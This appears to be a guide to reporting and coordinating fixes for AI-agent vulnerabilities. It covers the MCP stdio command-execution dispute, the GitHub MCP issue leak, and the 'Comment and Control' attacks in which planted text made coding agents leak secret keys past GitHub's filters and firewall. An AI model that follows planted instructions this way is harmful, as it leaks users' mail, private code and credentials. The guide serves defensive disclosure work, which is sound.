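> You closed our report because customers can turn on approval before the assistant sends mail. We agree that this works, since the assistant sent no mail in 40 sessions with approval on. But the option is off by default, and with default settings a stranger's web page made the assistant forward our test mail in 26 of 40 sessions. A customer who has never opened the settings page has not chosen that risk. Could you tell us whether your staff reproduced the failure, which rule you based your decision on, and whether you plan to change the default? Please also correct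 any errors above.

The second step, which starts with the questions at the end, is to get the decision and its reason in writing. "Intended" could mean that an engineer deliberately kept the default, or that an analyst read one paragraph of the report and chose a response from a menu. A written reason gives the finder something specific to answer and lets others judge the refusal later. The finder should also save dated copies of the policy and any documentation the vendor cites. Mindgard could show how Google's known-issues page had changed because it had screenshots from before and after.

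If the answer still misses the point, the finder can ask for another person to review the report. A report that the vendor closed within an hour has probably had only one reader. If the vendor rejected the report as "model safety", the finder can ask the security team to check the part about permissions or the network, and can name the control that would have stopped the harm. If the programme runs on a platform such as HackerOne, the finder can ask the platform's staff to mediate. They may get the vendor to explain its decision, but they can't make it fix anything.

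Tenable's experience shows that the right team may be in another company. Tenable first contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025. GitHub told it to use the HackerOne portal, which Tenable said it couldn't do. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that the newly published source code of Copilot Chat included instructions to report flaws to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft opened a case the same day. It eventually rejected the report, but Tenable now had a decision from a team that handled the product.

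The next step is to contact a coordinator such as CERT/CC, especially if the vendor has stopped answering or other companies' products might have the same flaw. The finder should send the vendor's written reason with the original report so the coordinator doesn't have to ask for it.

Publication is the last step. Before publishing, the finder should ask whether the programme's confidentiality rules still apply to a rejected report, because an "out of scope" decision may not lift them. The article should quote the vendor's reason and name any setting that protects users. It can leave out the working attack, as Rehberger's did.

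Some of the researchers in these cases skipped steps. Mindgard published six days after its first report, when Google had already reopened the ticket, but Mindgard's article still described the flaw as "deliberately unmitigated". If Mindgard had waited another week, it could have included the bug that Google filed that evening. PromptArmor had a better reason to move fast, because Rehberger had already made the underlying weakness public and people had just started giving Cowork their files.

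The evidence that publishing changes a vendor's decision is weak. Anthropic and Google both made concessions within days of an article, but Google had reopened Mindgard's report before anything appeared, and Anthropic defended its decision on Desktop Extensions after LayerX had published. The sample is also skewed, because a finder who wins a private appeal often has no reason to write about it. A private appeal takes little effort, so the travel-assistant tester should try one and keep 6 December as the publication date.

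## When neither side accepts the finding

Sometimes every company that receives a report agrees that the agent misbehaved, and each names another company that should deal with it.

Suppose a law firm uses the invented travel assistant to book its lawyers' trips, and the assistant reaches the firm's mail through another company's connector. The tester shows that the hotel page could make the assistant forward a lawyer's mail to a stranger, and reports this to everyone involved. The travel company blames the model for following instructions on a web page. The model provider blames the travel company's configuration, which let the model send mail without approval. The connector maker says its code correctly handled a valid request from an authorised account. The law firm doesn't reply because it has no address for such reports and its receptionist mistook the message for spam.

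All of these answers can be true. The model also forwarded mail in its provider's own harness, which supports the travel company's answer, and the approval option was off, which supports the provider's. The connector probably can't distinguish requests prompted by the lawyer from those prompted by a web page, because both look the same when they arrive. But each answer shows only that somebody else could have prevented the harm, so the tester should still ask each company whether it has a control that would have stopped the mail, and whether it will use it.

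Some companies define in advance which failures they are responsible for. HashiCorp makes Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys, and an MCP server that lets agents use it. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the underlying AI model and its "inherent vulnerabilities" from the threat model. That is reasonable, since HashiCorp can't retrain anyone's model. But several model providers exclude model behaviour from their security bounties, so if a model misuses an MCP server that is itself secure, the failure may fall outside both companies' rules.

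The deployer is often the hardest party to reach. Over a third of the AI vendors in the Edinburgh study had no reporting channel, and a law firm has even less reason to set one up. If the firm's website lists no security contact, the address in its privacy notice is a sensible second choice, because whoever reads that mail should recognise a leak of client data as a problem.

### How MCP starts a local program

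In 2026, neither side in a dispute over MCP accepted responsibility for a much larger finding. It concerned MCP servers that run on the same machine as the application using them. The application starts each server as a separate program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the basic text channels that operating systems give to programs. MCP's name for this arrangement is "stdio".

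The application starts the server with a command, which usually comes from a configuration file. Anthropic created MCP, and its software development kits (SDKs) include code that passes this command to the operating system, which runs it.

OX Security, which sells software-security tools, objected that the SDK never checks whether the command starts an MCP server. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces this behaviour to the official SDKs in every supported language. As flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains, the connection fails if the program isn't an MCP server, but by then the program has already run. Anyone who can choose the command can therefore do whatever the application could do on that machine.

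This matters only if an outsider can choose the command. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways in which this happened:

- Some applications had a settings page where a visitor, or anyone with an account, could enter a command.
- Others accepted only certain commands, but OX got round the restriction through the options that those commands take.
- In some coding agents, planted text could change the configuration file.
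- Some applications offered only remote servers on the settings page, but still accepted a request to start a local one.

OX counts more than 150 million downloads of affected software and more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers, and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. These totals are weak evidence of danger, because one developer may download a package many times and many applications never give outsiders access to the command. OX's tests are more convincing, because it ran commands on six live platforms and nine of the eleven MCP marketplaces it tried accepted a malicious test server.

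### The argument that developers must check the input

OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin, and published in April. Anthropic declined to change the protocol. Its reply, which flyingpenguin quotes from OX's report, included "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX also says that Anthropic considers input checking the developer's job. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic put on the record is "expected", and the fuller position comes from OX.

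A copy of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security policy helps to explain the position. In it, the maintainers write that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". The local server may run with the same privileges as the application, and a malicious server can already run code because somebody started it. On this view, the important decision is which program to start, and the application makes it.

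The policy doesn't quite settle OX's case. It explicitly excludes reports in which the application or the local server can only crash or block the other, but OX's attacker is a third party who reaches the command through a web page or planted text. The policy also accepts reports of injection bugs in the SDKs, so a finder could argue either way.

Integrators had some warning. According to Cantina, a security company, MCP's own guidance warns that setting up a local server risks running arbitrary code, and calls for the user's explicit consent and a sandbox. ARMO, another security company, accepts OX's research but points out that code editors, package installers and build tools have run commands from project files for years. ARMO thinks OX singled out MCP because of Anthropic's name.

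BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* also sets out an argument from flexibility. MCP is meant to be a universal standard, and its designers can't predict which programs developers will need to start, so a strict rule in the SDK would break some legitimate uses.

Other companies responded similarly. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for building AI applications, told OX that an application's author must check input from untrusted sources. The maintainers of FastMCP, a toolkit for MCP servers, replied that the specification requires starting a program. OX publishes a partial list of 13 products and projects whose makers rejected its report, including some from Amazon and NVIDIA. Some of these makers replied that the code runs in a sandbox. OX concedes that a sandbox protects other users' data, but says an attacker could still use the machine to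 mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of other traffic.

### The argument for a change at the source

OX's main reply is that thousands of developers now have to get the same check right. Many of them aren't security engineers, as BD TechTalks notes, and a mistake by any of them exposes the users of their application. A change in the SDK would protect every application that installed the update.

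The mistake keeps recurring. OX lists five similar flaws that other researchers had reported separately in 2025 and 2026. One was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool, which makes it hard to blame the mistake on careless outsiders.

OX proposed four changes, and flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic declined them all:

- Applications would start only servers described in a manifest, a file written in advance, instead of running any command they receive.
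- The SDK would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before building a command from changing input.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

Blocking programs looks like a weaker fix than OX suggests. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already allowed only certain commands, and OX got past that limit. According to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own agent-security software, this proves that developers can't solve the problem themselves. But a list inside the SDK would have the same gap if it allowed the same commands. If it blocked them, many ordinary local servers would probably stop working.

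The dangerous mode is easier to defend because it would let developers keep starting whatever they need, while making them notice when a stranger's input could reach the command. Some would switch it on without thinking, but a reviewer could at least search for it. After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to its security documentation that developers should use stdio adapters with caution, according to flyingpenguin, but such a warning helps only those who read it.

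### One identifier for each application

Because the SDK's makers saw no vulnerability, OX had to report the applications one by one. Many received a CVE, the industry's standard identifier for tracking a flaw. The table shows a selection, with the outcomes OX reported.

| Application | Who could supply the command | Identifier from OX's research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
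| Bisheng | Anyone who registered | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
| DocsGPT | Someone who altered a request to the server | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Upsonic | A user, despite a list of allowed commands | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
| Windsurf | The author of a page that the agent read | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |
| LangFlow | Anyone who could reach the server | None | All versions affected |
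| LettaAI | Someone who altered a request to the server | None | Patched on its own website |
| Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot | The author of planted text, if the user approved a change | None | Rejected |

Ownership depended on whether the user had approved the change, most clearly among the coding agents. In all of them, planted text could lead to a change in the MCP configuration. Windsurf made the change without asking the user, and got a CVE. The others asked at least once, and their makers counted the user's approval as permission, even if the user didn't know what the change would do. In OX's main post, one bullet lists Cursor with Windsurf as an example of an attack that needs no click, but the post later correctly describes Windsurf as the only agent where this was true.

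Reporting each application separately produced fixes, but fewer than some coverage suggests. SecurityWeek credits the research with patches for more than ten high or critical vulnerabilities. OX's own table of ten CVEs lists three applications with a patch, one with a warning, and six only as "reported". The advisory is a more reliable source for the CVE numbers than the main post, which gives Bisheng's number to another product, Jaaz.

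Anthropic is right about who wrote the faulty code. An application that runs commands typed by strangers has a bug, whatever the SDK does. OX has the better argument about prevention, because fixing LiteLLM doesn't protect the next application that makes the same mistake. A finder can accept both arguments and should send the application's maintainers a vulnerability report. The SDK's maintainers should get a request for a safer default, with the list of affected applications as evidence. If that request is labelled a vulnerability report, it is likely to get the answer OX received.

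The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has a process for part of this work. When someone reports a flaw in one official SDK, its maintainers check whether the others share it, and they refer defects in the specification to the specification's maintainers. A Security Interest Group handles disclosure questions that don't fit a single code repository, so it could help a finder whose evidence concerns several SDKs. It won't secure an individual product's settings, however, because the project's official page leaves step-by-step hardening guides to the makers of each product.

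### When every part works as designed

OX could point to a faulty application in most cases. But in May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described a leak through GitHub's MCP server that involved no defect in the server. An outsider posted an issue, a kind of public bug report, in a user's public repository. When the user asked an agent to look through the issues, the agent followed instructions planted in that one. It read the user's private repositories and copied details from them into a public one.

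GitHub's server had acted within the access the user had granted, so GitHub could truthfully say that its code had done what the agent requested. Invariant Labs placed the problem in the agent system as a whole. The user could still have prevented the leak by limiting the agent's access to one repository, and the application could have prevented it by asking the user before making private information public. Although GitHub had no bug to fix, it could offer a setting that keeps strangers' text away from agents with access to private data.

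A report on such a case should therefore describe the combination of permissions that allowed the leak, rather than a flaw in the server. The reporter could write, "An agent with this access can read text from strangers and publish private data in the same session. Could your server prevent that combination?" This asks the connector maker about its own product, though it can still decline to make a change.

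A multi-stage attack may pass through several companies' products. In July 2026, Rein Security reported a five-stage attack that could bypass the security controls of a major retailer's AI shopping assistant, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026). It helps to list the stages in order, noting for each one who runs the component and which control could have interrupted it. If a retailer owns the chat page and a cloud company runs the search behind it, each can then identify its own stage. The retailer should still get the whole chain, since interrupting one stage may stop the attack before the others are fixed.

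### Forward the report or name the model

Piao and colleagues propose that integrators help identify who should handle a report, because a finder may not know whom to tell, especially when the product doesn't reveal which model it uses. They say an application vendor should either run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to its model provider, or say openly which AI services it depends on and direct finders to those services' policies.

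Forwarding saves the finder time and lets the integrator attach logs, the exact model version and its own system prompt. The integrator is also a paying customer, so the provider may take its report more seriously than a stranger's. But the finder can no longer track the report, and the integrator might summarise it badly or consider its own part done once it has sent it on. A finder who agrees to forwarding should ask for the date it was sent, the provider's reference number and permission to speak to the provider directly.

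Naming the model is cheaper and would suit small companies that have no security team. It helps less when the provider refuses reports about model behaviour. Some integrators may object that naming the model would show competitors how they built the product, or that they switch between models too often to keep a page current. They could still give the name privately to someone who has reported a flaw.

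The proposal covers only the path from the application to the model. It has no step in which a provider warns the other companies whose products use the same model, and it leaves out connector makers. It also assumes that the upstream company will take responsibility for a report once it receives one, but in the MCP dispute, Anthropic had the report for about three months and decided there was nothing to fix.

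### What the law requires companies to pass on

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making forwarding compulsory. It sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. Even after reporting it, the manufacturer must deal with the vulnerability in its own product. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this duty from 11 December 2027.

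Article 14 applies earlier, from 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. It must also inform affected users. A tester who has only forwarded made-up messages from their own account hasn't shown active exploitation, so this duty wouldn't normally apply to the travel assistant. It might apply if the travel company's logs showed that a criminal had used the same trick on customers.

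It is less certain that a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers, counts as a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. Model weights that an integrator downloads and ships inside its product fit that description well. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed under its own responsibility. An integrator that rents a general-purpose model has neither designed it nor had it designed. A lawyer could still argue that the model is a component because the integrator builds it into a larger system, but a finder shouldn't tell a company that Article 13(6) plainly covers hosted models.

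The Act is also limited to products, so an assistant that exists only as a website may fall outside it, while a phone app and the maker's own servers behind it may be covered. The duty begins only when the manufacturer identifies a vulnerability. The Act defines this broadly to include any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, but a company that calls the behaviour expected will probably say it hasn't identified one.

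From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, including reports about third-party components in their products. This may help finders more than the forwarding rule, because it would give them somewhere to write at companies that now have no reporting channel.

The EU AI Act mostly covers information that model providers give to integrators, not the reverse. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation of a model's capabilities and limitations and to keep it up to date, with an exception for some open-source models. This has applied to new models since August 2025. The travel company could check the documentation for what its provider says about planted text. But the article doesn't require the travel company to send a finder's report to the provider, or the provider to tell every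 integrator about each failure it hears of. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access they will share, but a hotel-booking assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

An integrator's contract with its model provider may name a security contact or require notice of incidents. The finder isn't a party to that contract and usually can't enforce it, but can ask the integrator whether it has a duty or a channel for reporting model failures. An employee who looks up the answer may find a contact that isn't open to outsiders.

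### Where to send it first

With so little compulsion, the finder needs a rule that works even if nobody accepts the blame:

1. Report first to whoever can stop the harm soonest, even if another company seems more at fault.
2. If the behaviour also occurs outside that company's harness, report it to the model provider at the same time.
3. Tell each recipient that the other has a report.
4. Set a date for taking the case to a coordinator if nobody has agreed to act.

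Limiting the harm quickly comes before settling who is at fault, because the harm continues while the companies argue. In the MCP dispute, an application's maintainers could close their settings page within days, whatever Anthropic decided about the SDK. In the GitHub case, the user could narrow the agent's access the same afternoon. In the law firm's case, the quick step is a message to the firm's privacy address about turning approval on, sent alongside the report to the travel company, which can change the default for everyone.

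The second step saves the provider from reports it can't use. If the travel assistant's failure had disappeared in the reference harness, only the travel company would have received a report, with that result as evidence. Likewise, if a failure recurs in other products that share a connector or SDK, the maker of that component should be told.

If the finder tells each recipient about the other, neither company can assume that it is the only one able to act, and it is harder for either to pass the problem to someone who has already declined it. The finder can still leave out the integrator's name, as in the earlier report to the provider.

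The tester should contact the coordinator early enough to leave it time to work before publication. If the tester sends both reports on 7 September and plans to publish 90 days later, on 6 December, going to CERT/CC on 7 October would give the companies 30 days to accept or refuse the finding and leave the coordinator 60. If both companies refuse before 7 October, the tester has a reason to go sooner, since waiting out the 30 days would achieve nothing.

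Before that, one more message can test whether the refusals are final. If the travel company had blamed the model and the provider had blamed the configuration, the tester could write to the travel company:

> You told us this is a problem with the model, while the model's provider told us it depends on how an application sets its permissions. We don't think you and the provider need to agree on that before you protect your customers. In our tests, your approval option stopped the mail, and you control its default. Will you turn it on for everyone? If not, who do you think should act, and what have you asked them to do? If nobody has agreed to act by 7 October, we will send the case and both replies to CERT/CC.

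The provider would get a similar message, asking whether it will test newer versions against the page and warn integrators about unapproved sending. Either company can agree without admitting that the other was right.

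## Coordinating fixes by more than one party

If both companies answer that message and agree to act, each can interfere with the other's work. If the travel company announces its fix in October, attackers can read the announcement and try the same trick on other products that use the model. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the travel company may credit its own fix for the improvement. The companies need to agree on the order of the fixes, how to test them and when to publish.

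Security teams call this multi-party disclosure. FIRST, an international association of response teams, wrote the usual reference, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), with a US government agency. The guidelines cite Heartbleed as an example of the difficulties. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many vendors had built into their own products.

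FIRST describes vendors by their place in the supply chain. An upstream vendor supplies technology to a downstream vendor, and peer vendors are at the same level. In the travel example, the model provider and the connector maker are upstream of the travel company. Another travel app that uses the same model is a peer, and may have the same weakness without knowing it. FIRST advises vendors to set up contacts upstream and downstream before a flaw appears. Otherwise, an integrator may spend the first week of an embargo looking for someone at its provider to read the report.

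### When to bring in a coordinator

A coordinator is optional. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* has a diagram that labels the coordinator and the deployer "sometimes included". If two companies reply to the tester and accept the facts, the tester can manage the case in a shared e-mail thread.

FIRST recommends a coordinator when several vendors are involved, when one of them is hard to reach, or when the parties disagree, since a coordinator can do its own technical analysis. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds the case of a vendor with a history of threatening reporters, where the coordinator can act as a neutral third party or pass on the report without the reporter's name. Only three of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports, and CERT/CC's is one of them. They also found that few AI researchers knew about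 coordinators.

With agents, another good reason is that the finder often can't tell who else is affected. The tester has examined only one travel app. The provider may know which of its customers combine the model with mail and web browsing, but it won't give a stranger its customer list. It might be willing to warn those customers itself or work through a coordinator that keeps the list private.

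CERT/CC handles such cases on VINCE, its case platform, where the reporter and the vendors CERT/CC invites can discuss a flaw together. They all see the same description, so no vendor has to rely on another's summary.

A coordinator can't compel a vendor to write a fix, join a case or keep a secret. It also can't release a finder from confidentiality terms accepted through a bounty programme, so the finder should check those before opening a case. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, the parties negotiate the publication date, and if they can't agree, the case "may turn into Full Disclosure". The coordinator's main leverage is therefore the prospect of publication, which may not worry a company that has already decided to call the behaviour expected.

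Involving more people also makes a leak more likely, and a coordinator may have its own publication deadline. If the tester takes the travel case to CERT/CC on 7 October, they should first ask whether its deadline falls before 6 December. Other countries also have national teams, and those of Japan and the Netherlands worked with US agencies on CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). If more than one coordinator is involved, FIRST recommends choosing one to lead.

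### Tracking the case with Vultron

Vultron is a CERT/CC research project to design a common protocol for coordinating fixes between parties, so that organisations could exchange updates without all using one central platform. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* describes it as "not yet ready for production use", but anyone can use Vultron's way of describing a case in a spreadsheet.

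Vultron tracks three things about each vendor: whether it knows about the flaw, whether it has a fix ready, and whether the fix has been deployed. These happen in order, so a vendor can be in any of four positions, from not knowing about the flaw to having the fix in place. Vultron also tracks three things about the whole case: whether the flaw is public, whether anyone has published a working attack, and whether anyone has seen attackers exploit the flaw. These can occur in any combination, so there are 2³ = 8 possibilities.

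A case with one vendor can therefore be in 4 × 8 = 32 states. With n vendors, the number is 4ⁿ × 8, which is 128 for two vendors and 8,192 for five. Because there are so many possible states, a table with one row per vendor is more useful than a single answer to "Is the agent fixed?"

The questions about the whole case also help the parties decide when to end an embargo early. If attackers are already using the flaw, further silence mainly keeps customers from protecting themselves. The parties should agree at the start to hold a call the same day if any of the three events happens, since they will have little time to negotiate afterwards. Vultron also has separate models for each participant's progress on the report and for the state of the embargo.

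### Comment and Control

In October 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported an attack on one of Anthropic's coding agents. He and researchers at Johns Hopkins University then found that similar attacks worked on agents from Google and GitHub. They reported the flaws to each vendor separately, so the case gives some idea of what happens without a coordinator.

All three agents work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a code repository, such as a stranger proposing a change. The repository's owner gives the agent secret keys, for example to pay for its use of a model. Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026) describes an attack in which an outside attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The agent then collects the keys and puts them somewhere on GitHub where the attacker can read them, so the attack needs no other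 server.

Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for flaws. The tool copied the title of each change straight into its prompt. Claude ran the commands in a malicious title and posted the output as though it were a security finding. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also expose keys, and that Guan showed it could.

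Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins to test the other two. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment after reading text disguised as a trusted part of its prompt. The attack on GitHub's Copilot agent used a bug report containing instructions that were hidden on GitHub's normal page, so the person who assigned the report to Copilot would see only a harmless request. GitHub had added a filter to keep keys from the agent's commands, a scanner for keys in outgoing code and a network firewall, but the attack got past all three.

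Not every repository with one of these agents was exposed. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to workflows that run on changes proposed from a stranger's copy of a repository, though some owners change this setting. Guan doesn't estimate how many do.

| Vendor | Reported | Fix or award | Days | Bounty | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 39 | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
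| Google | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 83 | $1,337 | Added instructions to the agent's system prompt |
| GitHub | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 24 | $500 | Unclear |

The exact dates come from a republished summary, Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, so they are less certain than the bounties, which Guan himself reports. Lyons confirms the months of the first report, Anthropic's payment and GitHub's payment. The days in the table don't all measure the same thing, because Google's date is for the award and the fix may have come earlier or later. According to the summary, GitHub deployed a fix on 4 March, but in the resolution Guan quotes, GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was "actively exploring ways to further restrict this".

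GitHub had at first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan replied with code from Copilot showing that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. As in the Antigravity case, evidence that a protection had failed was more useful than an argument about what the agent should do.

Guan doubts that the fixes go far enough. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he says that Google added instructions to the Gemini agent but left it with the same tools. He also thinks the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work with a different command. He hadn't attempted a full bypass after Anthropic's fix, but his prediction is plausible because he names another ordinary command that reads the same information.

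Guan published on 15 April 2026, 180 days after the first report. By then, none of the vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE, according to Lyons and The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still on vulnerable versions. Anthropic's documentation warned that its tool "should only be used to review trusted PRs", meaning proposed changes from people the owner trusts, but someone who had installed the tool in September had little reason to reread the instructions in November.

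### What joint handling could have changed

GitHub received its report 114 days after Anthropic received the first one, and 75 days after Anthropic released its fix. FIRST warns that publishing a fix can reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products. Anthropic's change was in public code, so anyone who noticed it could have checked how other review agents handled the same kind of text. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a security company, covers the company's own findings and treats any published patch as public disclosure. By that rule, the flaw became public in November, when Google was still handling its report and GitHub had not received one.

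Some of the delay was unavoidable because the researchers had to find out whether the attack worked elsewhere. Still, once Anthropic had confirmed the first case, a coordinator could have asked the makers of similar agents to test their own products.

Engineers from the three companies could also have compared fixes. Anthropic blocked a command, Google changed a prompt, and GitHub already had protections around the running agent, which the attack got past. Comparing these might have led them to Guan's recommendation to give each agent only the tools and keys its job requires. An agent that reviews code, for example, may not need to run arbitrary commands. The engineers might not have taken this advice, since removing tools also removes features.

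In a joint case, GitHub could have acted both as the maker of Copilot, the subject of the report it received, and as the operator of Actions, the service that Anthropic's and Google's tools depend on. It could therefore protect users of all three tools. Techzine reports that GitHub's March 2026 roadmap for Actions includes tighter limits on secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic. Tighter limits would reduce what an attacker could steal. The firewall would help less against this attack, because the keys leave through GitHub, which the agent must be able to reach.

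The most likely benefit would have been a shared notice to users. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, has also found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose secrets when processing untrusted text. Vendors evidently examine each other's agents, but without advisories each team may have to rediscover what another already knows.

A coordinator couldn't have changed Anthropic's position that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", or made GitHub redesign the way Copilot runs by a certain date. With a single publication date, the slowest vendor can also hold up everyone else. If Guan had waited for GitHub to remove its architectural limitation, he might have waited a very long time.

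One way round this is to publish a partial, preliminary notice before a full fix exists, which FIRST suggests that parties consider. In November, Anthropic could have told existing users to require approval before the tool ran on outsiders' changes, without explaining the attack. The three companies could still have published the details together later.

Finders may also prefer to file separate reports because bounty programmes pay for them and coordinators don't. Guan's team received $1,937 in total from bounties. But a finder can file with each bounty programme first and then propose a joint case, if the programmes' rules allow it.

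### How model fixes and harness fixes differ

A provider that hosts its model can change it for every user at once. In Vultron's terms, the fix is ready and deployed on almost the same day. But many providers let integrators stay on a particular version so that their products don't change unexpectedly. An integrator that has done this won't get the fix until it switches to a newer version. If the provider lets people download the model's weights, it can't replace the copies they already have.

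A harness installed on customers' machines can take longer to fix everywhere, because some customers deliberately pin it to one version, as Guan found with the GitHub agents. The vendor can shorten the wait if it controls updates. The fix for an earlier flaw in Claude Code's confirmation prompts went out through automatic updates, and Anthropic withdrew versions before 1.0.24 and forced them to update (GitLab, 2025). The same company may therefore be able to fix its desktop tool within days while old copies of its GitHub tool remain in use for months.

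Deciding when a model is fixed is also harder, because training usually only makes a failure rarer. If the travel assistant's model used to follow the page's instructions in 65% of runs and now does so in 15%, it is unclear how to answer Vultron's yes-or-no question about a fix. The parties should agree on a target failure rate before they see the new results. Otherwise, the provider will be tempted to call any improvement a fix, and the tester will be tempted to treat any remaining failure as a refusal to fix the model.

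The improvement can also disappear if the provider trains its next model with different data. The new model may be better at most tasks but worse at resisting this kind of page. The provider can add a test for this, as software teams do to stop old bugs from returning, but it has to run the test many times and decide how large an increase in failures it will tolerate.

The party that fixes its side first may hide the other's flaw. This can happen with invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character in digital text a number, includes characters that screens don't display. An attacker can use them to hide instructions in an e-mail, so that a person sees a harmless message but the model also receives the instructions.

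Either the provider or the integrator can remove these characters before the model reads them. A provider's filter would protect every integrator, but it could damage legitimate text, because some of the characters join parts of emoji or control the shape of letters in languages such as Persian. The integrator knows better which characters its product needs. If the travel company filters them out, a tester who uses only its assistant will see no failures, but another application without the filter may still fail every time. The tester would have to send the characters directly through the provider's API to find out whether the model had changed.

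GitHub had a similar choice with the hidden text in bug reports given to Copilot. It could show that text to the person assigning the task, or remove it before the agent read it. Neither change would make the underlying model better at recognising malicious instructions.

Fixing only the demonstrated route can also leave others open. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security says each patch to Claude Code's GitHub workflow closed one hole and showed him where to look next.

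### A schedule for the travel assistant

The travel company can protect its customers before a better model is available. Google took the simplest kind of immediate step in June 2026, when it deleted three AI workflows after Pillar Security found a flaw in the agents that maintained one of Google's code repositories. According to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue Could Trigger* (2026), a stranger's bug report could make one agent post a command that started a second agent with more privileges. The second agent checked that the command came from a trusted account, but this check didn't block the command because the first agent was using a trusted account.

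Google deleted the three workflows. For the longer term, Pillar advised giving each bot its own account, narrowing the bots' permissions and requiring an approval that outside text can't produce. Those changes would take more work than deletion, which removed the exposed agents straight away. Deletion was easy for Google because it was both the maker and the deployer, and losing some automation didn't affect customers.

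Few companies will switch off a product they sell, but FIRST says vendors can offer a workaround even if it makes the service somewhat worse. For the travel company, that means requiring approval before the assistant sends mail. The parties could agree on this schedule:

| Date | Travel company | Model provider | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Receives its report | Receives its report | Tells each company that the other has one |
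| 14 September | Turns approval on for everyone | Reproduces the failure in its reference harness | Checks the default in a new account |
| 7 October | Agrees to the publication date | Agrees to the date and a target for the new model | Goes to CERT/CC if either has refused to act |
| 2 November | Makes the new model available in a test copy of the assistant | Releases a test version | Checks that the old model is still available |
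| 2 to 20 November | Shares its logs of the tests | Shares its own results | Tests each fix alone and both together |
| 23 November | Sends a draft notice to the others | Sends a draft notice to the others | Sends a draft article to both |
| 6 December | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |

The restriction comes a week after the report because it only changes a default. If the approval step runs on the travel company's server, it can protect people using old versions of the phone app. If it runs in the app, the company has to force an update or block old versions from sending mail. The tester should try at least one old version, since testing only a new account in the latest app would miss the problem.

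Between 14 September and 6 December, the travel company can tell customers that the assistant now asks before sending mail. The company doesn't need to mention web pages or the model. If anyone finds an attacker using the trick during that time, the parties should publish early and tell customers what to check.

If the provider misses the November date, publication can still go ahead. The travel company's restriction will have been in place for nearly three months, and the provider can say it is still working on the model. Other integrators would then know to add their own approval step. The tester might agree to a short delay if the new model is only days away, but shouldn't accept an open-ended one, which would give neither company much reason to finish.

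### Testing each fix alone and both together

Testing the assistant only with both changes in place would show whether customers are safer, but not which change helped. The tester therefore tries the old and new models, each with approval off and on. This doesn't require special access, because customers can still turn approval off in their settings.

As before, the tester counts attempts separately from mail that left, and declines every approval request. The results below are as invented as the rest of the example:

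| Model | Approval | Runs in which the agent tried to send mail | Runs in which mail left the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Old | On | 26 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| New | Off | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| New | On | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

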